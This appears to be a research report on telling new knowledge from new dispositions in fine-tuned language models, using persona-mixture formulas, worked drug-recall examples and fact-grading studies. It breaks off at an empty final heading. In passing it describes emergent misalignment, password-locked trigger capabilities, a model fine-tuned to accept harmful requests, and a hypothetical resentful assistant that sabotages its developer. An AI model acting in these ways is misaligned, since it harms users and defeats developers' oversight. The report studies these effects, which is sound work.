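# Separating new knowledge from new dispositions in fine-tuned language models

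## Personas, knowledge and dispositions in language models

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. Fine-tuning is a further round of training on a smaller, chosen dataset. It can change what a model knows, what it can do and how it tends to behave, often several of these at once. Researchers who study the character of these models therefore need a way to tell a new disposition from new knowledge.

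Suppose a research team writes several thousand news items, pharmacy notices and forum posts about the recall of a fictional blood-pressure drug, then fine-tunes a model on them. When a user asks about the drug, the model now names the batch, the month and the contaminant. Before training, it could have given those details only if the prompt mentioned the recall. In one sense the model can do something new, but its answer doesn't show whether its character has changed. An assistant that was blunt before training may be just as blunt afterward and simply know about the recall.

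### The persona mixture

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of books, code, articles and conversations. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given (the prompt). Predicting human writing well requires some model of the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, illustrates this with a short story in which a man must decide whether to recommend a former colleague for a job he wants himself. A plausible continuation depends on what each character knows and wants. The paper calls the characters that a model learns to simulate "personas".

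In this report, a persona is a character with a consistent pattern of traits, values and style. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, use the word more narrowly, for a bundle of attributes such as being a middle-aged grocery executive who bowls. They treat personality as what shapes how those attributes are expressed.

On the mixture view, a model's output is a weighted average of what its personas would say:

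p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) · p(y|z, x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response and z is a persona. The left side is the probability that the model answers x with y. p(z|x) is the weight of persona z given the prompt; for example, physicians have more weight than comedians when the prompt is in the style of a medical journal. p(y|z, x) is the probability of the response if that persona were certainly the speaker. The sum runs over all personas.

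Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, derive the same formula, with an integral in place of the sum, from how pretraining works. The training text comes from many speakers in many unlabelled states of mind. A model that minimises its prediction error on such text approaches the text's own distribution, provided that the data are representative and the training converges. This idealisation can be tested, because it implies that the model should predict human replies about as well as its own. Kang and colleagues found that this was nearly true of base models. After instruction tuning (fine-tuning to follow requests), models predicted their own output very well and human text markedly less well, so the formula describes them less accurately.

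The formula also does not describe the mechanism inside the network. *R$^2$A* (2026) splits generation into selecting a persona and realising it, and adds that the split describes a function and does not require two separate modules. Researchers cannot simply read the weights p(z|x) off the network.

Under the formula, training can change how often a model gives certain advice without changing any of its personas. Suppose that a base model has only two personas, a careful pharmacist and a breezy salesman, and that a question about the drug gives them weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The pharmacist advises calling the doctor nine times in ten, and the salesman does so one time in ten. The model then gives that advice with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. Training that moves the weights to 0.8 and 0.2 raises that probability to 0.74.

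Reweighting the personas cannot explain how the model learned about the recall. If neither persona would have named the right batch more than once in a million answers before fine-tuning, no weighted average of the two could exceed that rate. The documents must have changed the second term, p(y|z, x), probably for both personas, so that the pharmacist now cites the batch with a warning and the salesman cites it with a joke.

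A response that no reweighting of existing personas could produce is weak evidence of a new persona, because new information or damage to the model can also produce it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes between a shift of weight away from the usual assistant persona and a decline in the model's ability to keep personas distinct. In the study, models role-played diverse personas and answered a questionnaire on moral values before and after fine-tuning on insecure code, with secure code as a control. The results suggest that the personas became coarser and more binary, which would change p(y|z, x) across personas without adding a new one.

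### Fine-tuning as a choice among characters

The persona selection model describes what happens when developers turn a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on dialogues between a user and a character that Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. *The persona selection model* formally states that pretraining supplies a distribution over personas, and with it a range of hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example is then evidence that adds weight to the hypotheses that predicted its response and takes weight from those that predicted the opposite. The result is still a distribution, so the content of a particular conversation can shift it further. One predicts the finished system's behavior by asking what the Assistant would do.

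Several odd results fit the persona account. Models trained to write insecure code for users who did not ask for it also express hostility to humans in unrelated conversations. This hostility does not appear when the users in the training examples request insecure code, even though the code is the same. On this account, writing insecure code is evidence of malice when nobody asked for it, but of obedience when the user did. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by giving the number of US states as 38.

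These explanations came after the results, which limits their weight. Many people write insecure code through ignorance, so a sceptic can argue that a null result would have fitted the theory equally well. This objection is weaker for the bird names, since few modern writers use them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adds some evidence from a model's internal activity. It extracted, early in pretraining, directions in that activity that correspond to traits, and found that they still steered the same traits in the finished assistant.

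Marks and colleagues deliberately leave the theory loose. They allow for new capabilities, since no character in the pretraining text knows Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, and the model must learn during fine-tuning that the Assistant knows it. They also don't claim that the theory fully explains behaviour. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter summary, places the refinements "roughly within the space of existing personas". The word "roughly" is important because it leaves room for refinements that fall partly outside that space.

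Their post also discusses a stricter view, under which fine-tuning is conditioning in the sense of probability theory, that is, updating a distribution on evidence by Bayes' rule. In the notation above, each persona's new weight is proportional to its old weight multiplied by the probability that the persona would have given every response in the training set. The second term of the mixture does not change. The tuned model would remain a pure predictor of text, but with different probabilities for who is speaking.

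The stricter view can, in a way, accommodate the drug recall. Marks and colleagues describe hypotheses about the whole hidden context of a text, and one of these could be that the recall took place. The documents would then be evidence for that hypothesis. But Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero, so the hypothesis must have had some weight from the start. If a weight of one in a trillion is enough, almost any behaviour lies "inside" the base model, and the view loses most of its content. A useful version has to refer to accessible support, meaning the behaviours that finite sampling and search can reach.

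Marks and colleagues judge the conditioning view "somewhat too strong for the empirical evidence", partly because of an experiment with coin tosses. In the prompt, a user tells the model that it will get a harmless maths problem about dice if the coin lands heads, and a request for a script that would help to poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The user's message breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variants, it leaned substantially towards the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically stayed near even odds. Since the missing word is part of the user's message and the coin is fair, a model that was only predicting text would have no reason to favour the Assistant's preferred result. Researchers have also found internal features that exist only after post-training,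 though in one study these made up under 1% of the total.

Neither finding shows that there is a new character. The preference for dice over mass poisoning is an ordinary trait of a decent person, and it may have carried over from the Assistant to text by other speakers. The experiment is evidence against pure conditioning but not against the looser theory.

Later work suggests that personas also share parts. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that a default persona influences the personas that particular prompts call up. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to accept harmful requests when there was no system prompt (a standing instruction at the top of a conversation). Acceptance rose from 0% to 100% under that condition, and from 0% to 26.2% under an explicit instruction to refuse, which was not used in training. Across 120 fine-tuned models, behaviour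 spread more widely when the training prompt called up a persona close to the default. The correlation between distance from the default and narrowness of spread was 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. One training run can thus change many personas in the mixture at once, so a broad change in behaviour does not prove that the model has acquired a persona from outside the mixture.

### Knowledge, capability and disposition

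Three definitions keep the drug case in order.

- **Knowledge** is information about the world that a model can draw on in its answers, for example that the manufacturer recalled a certain batch in March.
- **Capability** is what a model can do when the situation calls for it, for example work out a schedule for tapering the dose.
- **Disposition** is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way across situations, given what the model knows and can do. A model that mentions the recall to a patient who only asked whether to take the tablet with food has a disposition to volunteer warnings.

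Research on measurement mostly calls dispositions "propensities". *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) describes a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but gives some people worse assignments because of their age or gender. It can find the best allocation when those attributes are absent, so its failure comes from a tendency rather than a lack of skill.

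They also treat capability and propensity as mathematically different. More capability always raises the chance of success on a task, but a propensity has an ideal range and can cause failure on either side of it, as when an investor is too reckless or too timid. To estimate a model's propensity, they wrote easy questions, so that a wrong choice would reflect its propensity and not the difficulty of the question.

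Knowledge needs the same care, because it changes how often a model shows a disposition. One of the four test propensities is ultracrepidarianism, the habit of pronouncing on things one does not know. If a model with this habit learns the facts about the recall, it will make fewer unfounded statements about the drug. The habit may be exactly as strong as before, but the model now has fewer gaps in its knowledge of the drug.

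The reverse confusion is also possible. In a thought experiment by Marks and colleagues, a base model has learned two personas: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers then train the model to be well informed in general but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. Its answers about the Olympics could be identical in both cases. A researcher would have to ask about other things in the same conversation, such as an event from 2022, to tell whether the model was simulating a lying Alice or had switched to Bob.

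### Training that breaks the mixture trivially

Learning new facts is the simplest way for a fine-tuned model to produce outputs outside the base model's mixture of personas, as in the drug recall example. The tuned model produces strings that depend on information the base model never had, and any persona with that information could produce them too.

After training, a model can also state things that appear nowhere in its training data. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses the term "out-of-context reasoning" for cases in which a model reaches a conclusion by non-trivial reasoning that is absent from the prompt. The reasoning may happen inside the network as it answers, or during training. If one set of documents reports the recall and another names the drug's only factory, the model may connect the factory with the contamination on its own. Researchers usually supply such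 information through synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on generated texts that presuppose a chosen claim. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) reports that this method often, though not always, implants something that behaves like genuine belief. Anthropic lists the method as one of the three steps it uses to align Claude.

A password-locked model shows a capability only when a given string is in the prompt. For example, it might solve hard equations with the string but get them wrong without it. This pattern is new, because nothing in the base model would link an arbitrary string with algebra. Training has added a trigger and perhaps some skill, and it can do so without changing the model's values.

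### Predicting the tuned model

Knowing the characters in the pretraining text well may or may not be enough to predict what a tuned model will do. Marks and colleagues ask whether someone who fully understood the Assistant character would ever be surprised by the system. If not, aligning an assistant reduces to giving that character safe intentions, and auditors can search for familiar traits such as deceit, ambition or resentment. If so, some of the system's conduct may come from a source that no list of human or fictional types contains. Marks and colleagues don't claim to know which is right, and they think it plausible that the persona theory will explain less as developers scale up post-training. Evidence on how much fine-tuning adds is already mixed. Models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes in one study they cite, but in another, small models seemed to learn to solve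 hard chess puzzles from scratch.

If researchers mistook a new fact for a new character, they would give auditors a reason to abandon a method that still works. The opposite mistake would leave auditors looking for the wrong traits. Knowing which persona a model has learned is also not enough to predict how it will generalize. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) measured how often fine-tuned models showed a persona inside and outside the training domain, and found that the two rates often fall on a straight line after a standard statistical transformation. For an unsafe persona, the line was steeper when training updated early layers and flatter when it updated deep ones, in all ten pairs of domains compared.

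## What it means for behaviour to lie outside the base model's personas

To claim that a fine-tuned model behaves outside the base model's personas, a researcher needs a definition of "outside" that learning new facts, such as from a few thousand documents about a drug recall, cannot satisfy by itself. A language model assigns some probability to almost every response, so the researcher cannot use the most literal definition, that the base model could never have produced the response.

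### Why non-zero probability is too weak a test

A model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score s, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

A language model computes token probabilities using exponentials, which are always positive, so every token gets some probability. So does every sequence of tokens, since its probability is the product of the probabilities along the way. Suppose an answer naming the recalled batch is forty tokens long and the base model gives each token a probability of one in a thousand. The whole answer has a probability of 10⁻¹²⁰. Nobody will ever see the base model write it, yet it belongs to the model's support, the set of outputs with non-zero probability. By that standard, no fine-tuned model does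 anything new. Some software sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero before sampling, but then which behaviours count as new would depend on the software's settings.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, replace strict support with accessible support, meaning the behaviours that a model can practically produce with a finite budget for sampling, search and optimisation. In their landscape metaphor, behaviours in a "basin" appear under ordinary sampling, while those in a "tail" are rare but turn up when a researcher draws many responses. Behaviours behind a "barrier" need a run of unlikely intermediate steps, as a long proof does, so drawing additional complete answers seldom helps. The remaining behaviours are in the unsupported region, where the base model has nothing for training to amplify.

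Li and Liu present this as a diagnostic idea with no single method of estimation. Whether a behaviour counts as outside the base model's personas depends on the base model, the decoding method, the measure of success and the computing budget, so a study has to state all four. The budget matters because rare behaviours take many samples to detect. If a behaviour appears at rate r, a researcher needs about 3/r independent samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Three thousand samples without an instance therefore exclude only rates above roughly one in a thousand, and only for the prompts tried.

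### Reweighting and where it breaks down

Li and Liu want to separate training that makes a reachable behaviour more common from training that makes a new behaviour reachable. They model the tuned distribution q as the one that minimises

E_q[E(x,y)] + β · KL(q ‖ p0)

Here p0 is the base model's distribution, and E(x,y) is an "energy", which is low for responses that the training favours. E_q denotes an average over responses drawn from q. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from the base model, and β sets the price of moving. Minimising this expression, with the condition that the probabilities add up to one, gives

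q*(y|x) ∝ p0(y|x) · exp(−E(x,y)/β)

Each response's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor, then rescaled by a constant so that all the probabilities sum to 1. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, the energy is the negative of the reward. For fine-tuning on example responses, Li and Liu solve for the energy that makes q* equal the distribution of the examples, p_demo, and get −β log(p_demo/p0).

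Under the formula, a rare behaviour can become common without any new capability. A response that is initially a million times rarer than its rival becomes equally likely once its energy is 13.8β lower than the rival's, because the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8. As p0 approaches zero, the required gap grows without limit, and when p0 is zero, no finite factor can raise the probability. Li and Liu treat this singularity as the boundary between eliciting a capability and creating one.

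The formula alone doesn't locate that boundary, though. A softmax never reaches zero, and the advantage an answer needs grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, so even the forty-token answer with probability 10⁻¹²⁰ needs a finite advantage of about 276β over a near-certain rival. The backwards definition of energy also makes any tuned softmax model a reweighting of its base, so the distinction is informative only because of the practical budget.

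A new fact such as the batch number also crosses the boundary. Li and Liu accept this, and list new information with search, interaction and tool use among the things that can expand what a model can reach. This is sensible when studying capability, but a study of character that used the same boundary would mistake a new fact for a change in character.

### The same personas, given the new facts

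A better comparison gives the new facts to the base model's personas as well. The null hypothesis, meaning the ordinary explanation that a study has to reject before it claims anything more, is then

p1(y|x) = Σ_z w_z · p0(y|z, k′, x)

The left side is the tuned model's probability of giving response y to question x. On the right, k′ stands for the facts in the training documents, and p0(y|z, k′, x) is the probability that persona z of the base model would give that response if it knew those facts. Researchers can approximate this term by putting the facts in the untuned model's prompt. The weights w_z are non-negative, add up to one and stay the same for every question.

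The claim that the tuned model has a new character then means that, over a stated set of questions, no weighting of the informed personas comes close to the tuned model. Knowing the batch number cannot support this claim, because the informed personas know it too. Using the number in a way that no weighting of those personas reproduces could support it.

Researchers who claim that a behaviour lies outside the base model's personas have to specify the personas they tried, the facts in k′, the questions and scoring rules, and the distance they will treat as more than sampling error. A mistake in any of these can make it look as if the model has a new character. For instance, if they leave a fact out of k′, its effects will look like a disposition.

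### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Researchers question a model about blood-pressure treatment and measure how often its replies lecture the user and how often they advise against a drug that has been recalled. They have found three personas in the base model, a clerk, a nurse and a sales representative, and they measure both rates for each persona before and after telling it about the recall.

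| Persona | Lectures, not told | Advises against drug, not told | Lectures, told | Advises against drug, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Nurse | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Sales representative | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The tuned model lectures in 0.2 of its replies and advises against the drug in 0.8. If we plot each persona with its lecturing rate on the horizontal axis and its advice rate on the vertical axis, every mixture of the untold personas lies in the triangle between them. The tuned model lies outside this triangle. Subtracting the lecturing rate from the advice rate gives 0.1 for the clerk, 0.1 for the nurse and −0.4 for the sales representative. No weighted average of these can exceed 0.1, but the tuned model's difference is 0.6. The nearest point of the triangle is (0.45, 0.55), an equal mixture of clerk and nurse, at a distance of √(0.25² +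 0.25²), or about 0.35. This distance does not by itself show that training produced a new character that warns people without lecturing them.

Replies that advise against the drug without a lecture are not new. Even before hearing of the recall, the clerk advises against the drug in 20% of replies and lectures in only 10%, so at least 10% of replies must advise against it without a lecture. Such replies are well within accessible support, but personas that haven't been told of the recall cannot match their frequency. The batch number is outside accessible support because the base model cannot reach it, although the same personas would use it as soon as they knew it. Accessible support and the persona mixture therefore have different boundaries.

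Telling the personas about the recall moves the triangle. With weights of about 0.85 for the clerk, 0.11 for the nurse and 0.04 for the sales representative, they reproduce the tuned model:

lecturing: 0.85 × 0.1 + 0.11 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 0.7 ≈ 0.2

advising against the drug: 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.11 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.4 ≈ 0.8

The tuned model behaves mostly like a clerk who has heard the news.

This fit is weaker evidence than it looks. With three personas and two rates, every point inside the triangle has exactly one set of weights, so any such point would have fit. A third rate would test the weights. Suppose the informed personas ask about the user's other medicines in 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 of their replies. The same weights then predict a rate of 0.29 for the tuned model. A measured rate of 0.7 would refute the null hypothesis for these personas, because the other two rates have already fixed the weights.

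The informed comparison can also reveal a change that the uninformed one would not. A tuned model at (0.3, 0.3) lies inside the original triangle, with weights of about 0.69, 0.11 and 0.20. But every informed persona advises against the drug at least 40% of the time, so the model lies outside the informed triangle. Either it has not learned about the recall or it disregards the recall in a way that none of the three personas does. The researchers would have to ask it about the recall directly to find out which.

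Whether the tuned model's behaviour lies outside the base model's personas depends on which personas are on the list. If the researchers had also found a terse emergency dispatcher at (0.1, 0.9), the tuned model would have fallen among the original personas without any new facts.

### One set of weights for all questions

In the general form of the mixture, the weights depend on the prompt. If they can vary freely between questions, the original personas already reproduce the tuned model. Suppose that one question measures lecturing and another measures advice. For the lecturing question, a weight of 6/7 on the clerk and 1/7 on the nurse gives 0.2. For the advice question, swapping the two weights gives 0.8. With free weights, the three personas can reach every combination of a lecturing rate between 0.1 and 0.8 and an advice rate between 0.2 and 0.9. If, for each behaviour, one persona always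 shows it and another never does, free weights can reproduce any pattern of rates. A claim of new character therefore requires the same weights across questions. When both rates come from a single prompt, the weights are automatically the same.

Whether real models share weights across prompts is an empirical question. Base models need weights that vary with the prompt, since a few lines of dialogue can commit the model to a particular speaker. Kang and colleagues argue that instruction tuning largely removes personality's dependence on the prompt, after which context mainly changes other parts of the speaker's state, such as goals. If so, shared weights suit a finished assistant better than they suit its base model.

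Zhao and colleagues defined the narrowness of a trained behaviour as its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. When they trained models to mention goblins under particular system prompts, average narrowness was 63.5 percentage points, a gap that no shared weights could describe. It fell to 4.8 points when they had first trained the same behaviour without a system prompt. Whether the assumption holds can depend on a model's training history, so researchers should test it on each model.

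The view of fine-tuning as conditioning offers a compromise between fixed and free weights, in which training multiplies each persona's old weight by a factor m_z that is the same for every prompt:

p1(z|x) ∝ m_z · p0(z|x)

The weights may now differ between questions, but only as far as the base model's weights already did. In the example, the free solution needs nurse-to-clerk odds of 1 to 6 on the lecturing question and 6 to 1 on the advice question, a 36-fold rise. Multiplying the odds on both questions by the same factor cannot create that rise, so it must already be present in the base model. Researchers could check for it by fitting weights to the base model's own answers.

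*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* reports a linear relationship between persona rates inside and outside the training domain, which partly supports this compromise, but the slope varied with the depth of the updated layers. In the simplest case, where one persona always shows the behaviour and the others never do, a common factor would keep the slope close to one at any depth. The compromise is therefore an approximation, and a study that adopts it should report how much its conclusion changes under fully shared weights.

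### Whether beliefs belong to the persona

One can object that separating z from k′ is artificial. Marks and colleagues list beliefs among the traits of the Assistant persona, along with its preferences, goals and sense of humour, and Kang and colleagues include beliefs in the speaker's hidden state. If beliefs are part of a persona, an assistant that believes the recall happened is a slightly different persona from one that has never heard of it, and learning a new fact produces a new persona by definition.

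That definition is coherent, but it makes the claim true of any model trained on more recent news than its predecessor, so an auditor learns nothing from the claim. It is more useful to treat z as a rule for responding to facts. The clerk who has heard of the recall and the clerk who hasn't are then the same persona with different information.

Marks and colleagues make a related distinction about mistakes. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the correct temperature. They attribute many of the stranger errors of AI assistants to limits of the underlying model, but attribute intentions to the character.

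The objection is stronger for beliefs that suggest a particular character. Marks and colleagues consider an Assistant that believes humans have mistreated it, which the model might portray as resentful and willing to sabotage its developer. If k′ contains documents that assert the mistreatment, the informed personas may also become resentful, and the null hypothesis will then account for the resentment. This result is in one sense correct, since existing characters would act this way if they held the belief, but an auditor would still want to know about the sabotage. Researchers can address this by listing the facts in k′ and reporting the comparison with and without the contentious ones.

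Analysts should also take k′ from the training documents before they look at the test answers. Otherwise they could attribute any model's rudeness to new knowledge by supposing the model had learned that users enjoy insults.

### What behaviour cannot show about motive

Even when the facts are held fixed, the same behaviour can serve different goals. A model that advises against the recalled drug may aim to protect patients or to damage the manufacturer.

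Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove an exact version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which scores each action in each state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π, a choice of action for every state. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. An observer who knows the environment and the complete policy looks for a planner and reward function such that p(R) = π. They show that for every policy and every reward function there is a planner that satisfies this equation, because one can choose the planner that outputs π whatever the reward. More observation doesn't help, because the observer already knows what the agent would do in every state.

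A preference for simple explanations may not exclude such a planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the planner and reward pair, in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They prove that some empty explanations are within a small constant of the simplest possible. In one, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner's output does not depend on it; in another, the agent is rewarded for doing exactly what it does. They also prove that if (p, R) fits the behaviour, then a pair with the opposite reward and a planner that acts against that reward fits too, and is about as simple. They conjecture, with supporting arguments, that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the simplest ones.

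Their poker example shows that one action can fit opposite goals when paired with different beliefs. Alice holds a full house and decides to call. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confident play that he has the better hand. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure and be sure what its variables meant could tell which goal she had.

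The informed mixture doesn't depend on solving this problem. It compares the tuned model's behaviour with the personas' behaviour without attributing goals to either, and the theorem doesn't limit such comparisons. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar division in economics between structural models, which infer preferences by assuming that people maximise expected reward, and reduced-form models, which summarise behaviour without that assumption. Reduced-form models are often less useful for predicting behaviour in conditions the data don't cover. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation over time, so reduced-form methods had almost no data from which to predict the effects of a tax cut, and economists estimated car owners' preferences instead. Similarly, a persona comparison built on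 questions about tablets gives little basis for predicting what the model would do if it controlled a pharmacy's stock.

Behaviour alone doesn't determine an agent's motive, so inferring the motive requires further assumptions, usually that the agent chooses optimally. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that if this is true and the observer can place the agent in any environment, a few environments are enough to remove the ambiguity that comes from having seen too few situations. The scale of the reward remains arbitrary, which is harmless. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives conditions for identifying the reward when actions affect the state linearly and the observer watches two agents. Each agent's policy confines certain coefficients of the reward to a line, so if the two lines aren't parallel, at most one set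 of values for those coefficients fits both policies.

Under weaker assumptions, an observer can infer less about an agent's reward from its behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, assume that an agent plans in the same way across similar environments. This isn't enough, because an agent with the opposite goal and a reversed planner would fit the same behaviour. They therefore also assume either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer knows its true reward on some tasks. In simulated navigation tasks, learning the planner from data worked better than assuming a wrong one, but the errors from approximating the planner with a neural network outweighed the gain from learning it. Knowing the type of agent isn't always enough either. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse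 Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that when agents discount the future non-exponentially, as people seem to do, their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward to identify the best policy.

The known reward is the easiest condition to imitate with language models. Researchers can instruct the untuned model to play a clerk who wants to protect patients, then one who wants to ruin the manufacturer, and look for questions that the two answer differently. If a rival company's drug contains the same contaminant, the protective clerk should warn against both products, while the hostile one has a reason to mention only the manufacturer's. The tuned model's answer is then evidence about its motive, provided that it pursues its aims roughly as the two scripted clerks do.

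## Finding out which facts the base model already knew

The comparison with informed personas requires a list of the facts that training added, k′ in the notation above. The training documents may also contain facts that the base model already learned in pretraining, so researchers have to sort the documents' contents and then test each fact on the base model before any fine-tuning.

### An inventory of the training data

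Suppose the drug-recall team has a mixed collection of news items, notices and sample dialogues. Its contents fall into five kinds.

| Kind of item | Example | Why it needs its own entry |
|---|---|---|
| World fact | A notice names the contaminant | The base model may know it already |
| Statement about the model | A forum post claims that the assistant failed to warn patients last year | It may change how the model portrays itself |
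| Trigger | A reference code that always precedes a terse reply | Nothing in pretraining links the code with terseness |
| Skill | Worked examples of converting a dose from one drug to another | Only graded tasks can show whether the base model has it |
| Demonstration of a trait | A reply that raises the recall with a patient who asked about food | It trains the disposition directly |

One text can need several entries. For example, a dialogue in which the assistant volunteers the batch number contains a fact and also demonstrates volunteering information. If the team records it only as a fact and the tuned model later volunteers warnings, the team will attribute that behavior to the fact instead of the demonstration.

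Facts are harder to find in ordinary training data, where they appear in passing. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) worked with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and replies. They had a second language model flag the examples that contained facts. They then generated short questions about those facts and graded each question by how reliably the model being fine-tuned could answer it before training.

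### Grading each fact

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced the grading method in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, questions with known answers, such as where a person was born or who founded a company. Since a base model only continues text, each prompt began with four solved questions of the same type (a few-shot prompt). The choice of solved questions affects the answer, so they used ten different sets. For each set they recorded one greedy answer, where the model picks the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question.

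| Grade | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always correct | Not needed for the grade | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes correct | Not needed for the grade | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never correct | Sometimes correct | 17% |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36% |

For example, when asked where Benedict is, the model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas but never Hubbard County, so the fact counted as Unknown. The label seems fairly accurate, since after fine-tuning on other facts, the models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. Using fewer than ten prompts made the label less accurate. Scoring by exact wording also causes some errors. In a check of 100 answers marked wrong, ten paraphrased the correct answer or gave it at a different level of detail.

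The model may still contain some trace of a fact labelled "unknown". By the 3/r rule, 160 sampled answers with none correct rule out only success rates above about 2%, for those prompts and settings. Drawing more samples may not settle the question. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers per question from three models, using about 1,700 questions, and trained a simple classifier to recognise correct answers from the models' internal activity. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in the 1,000 samples. Fine-tuning might lead a model to state such a fact without adding new knowledge.

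A recognition test, in which the model judges whether a proposed answer is correct, catches some of these cases with little effort. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. It tested them after each epoch (one pass through the training data). The models learned to judge an answer before they could produce it, and they kept the ability to judge better than the ability to produce when training continued on unrelated facts. A recognition test has to include plausible wrong answers, because otherwise a model that accepts every answer would pass.

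Recognition is a poor substitute for sampling, though. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) also tried marking facts as unknown when the base model gave the true answer a low probability of being correct. The tuned model later answered more of these facts correctly than it did for an equal number marked unknown by sampling, so more of the labels had been wrong. The drug-recall team could grade each fact by sampling and use recognition to flag doubtful cases. It would ask the base model for the contaminant in several phrasings, then ask it to pick the true one from a list of plausible contaminants.

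Gekhman and colleagues decided against inventing facts, which would seem to avoid all this work, because a made-up property of a made-up subject represents only a small part of what models learn in practice, and a made-up property of a real subject may contradict something the model knows. The recall of a fictional drug is an example of the first kind and can be graded unambiguously. A fictional recall of a real drug would compete with what the base model has read about that drug's safety.

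### What happened when models learned unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues used these grades to build training sets of 6,142 questions with different shares of Unknown facts, then trained a model on each set for 50 epochs. They tested each model on questions whose subjects and answers did not appear in the training set.

The models learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When accuracy peaked, after five to ten epochs, they had learned most of the known facts and few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference at that point. After 50 epochs the models had learned everything, and those with more Unknown facts did worse on the test. A linear formula fits the results well (R² = 0.86):

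accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · N_known/N − 8.3 · N_unknown/N

Accuracy is in per cent, N is the size of the training set, and the other two quantities count the known and Unknown training facts that the model has learned. If half of the set is Unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%. Learning the Unknown half as well should lower its accuracy to 36.4%.

Much of the lost accuracy was on facts the base model had known best. A model trained only on Unknown facts answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions correctly at the best stopping point, but 55.8% after 50 epochs. A model trained on HighlyKnown facts for 50 epochs scored 98.4%. Accuracy also fell on question types that weren't in the training set, though the coefficient was smaller, at −3.0.

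Training also affected how well models answered questions about half-known (MaybeKnown) facts. Models scored 69.9% on MaybeKnown test questions after training on other MaybeKnown facts, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown ones. Fine-tuning can therefore make a fact easier to retrieve even when the training data doesn't include it.

These are early results from one model and very short answers, but Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and got the same main result. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed level.

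Gekhman and colleagues took the decline as a sign that the model was learning to give answers with no basis in its knowledge, which would be a change of disposition. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching models invented facts about entities with either realistic names, such as "Bergadena" for a city, or random identifiers. A general habit of guessing should have done equal harm in both cases. But the realistic names caused more forgetting as the number of facts grew, while the random identifiers caused almost none, even with a million facts. Most of the decline therefore looks like interference between similar names, in which the model loses facts it had. A researcher who sees a tuned model make more mistakes about familiar drugs can't conclude that it has become more prone to guessing.

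### Training on facts alone can change a disposition

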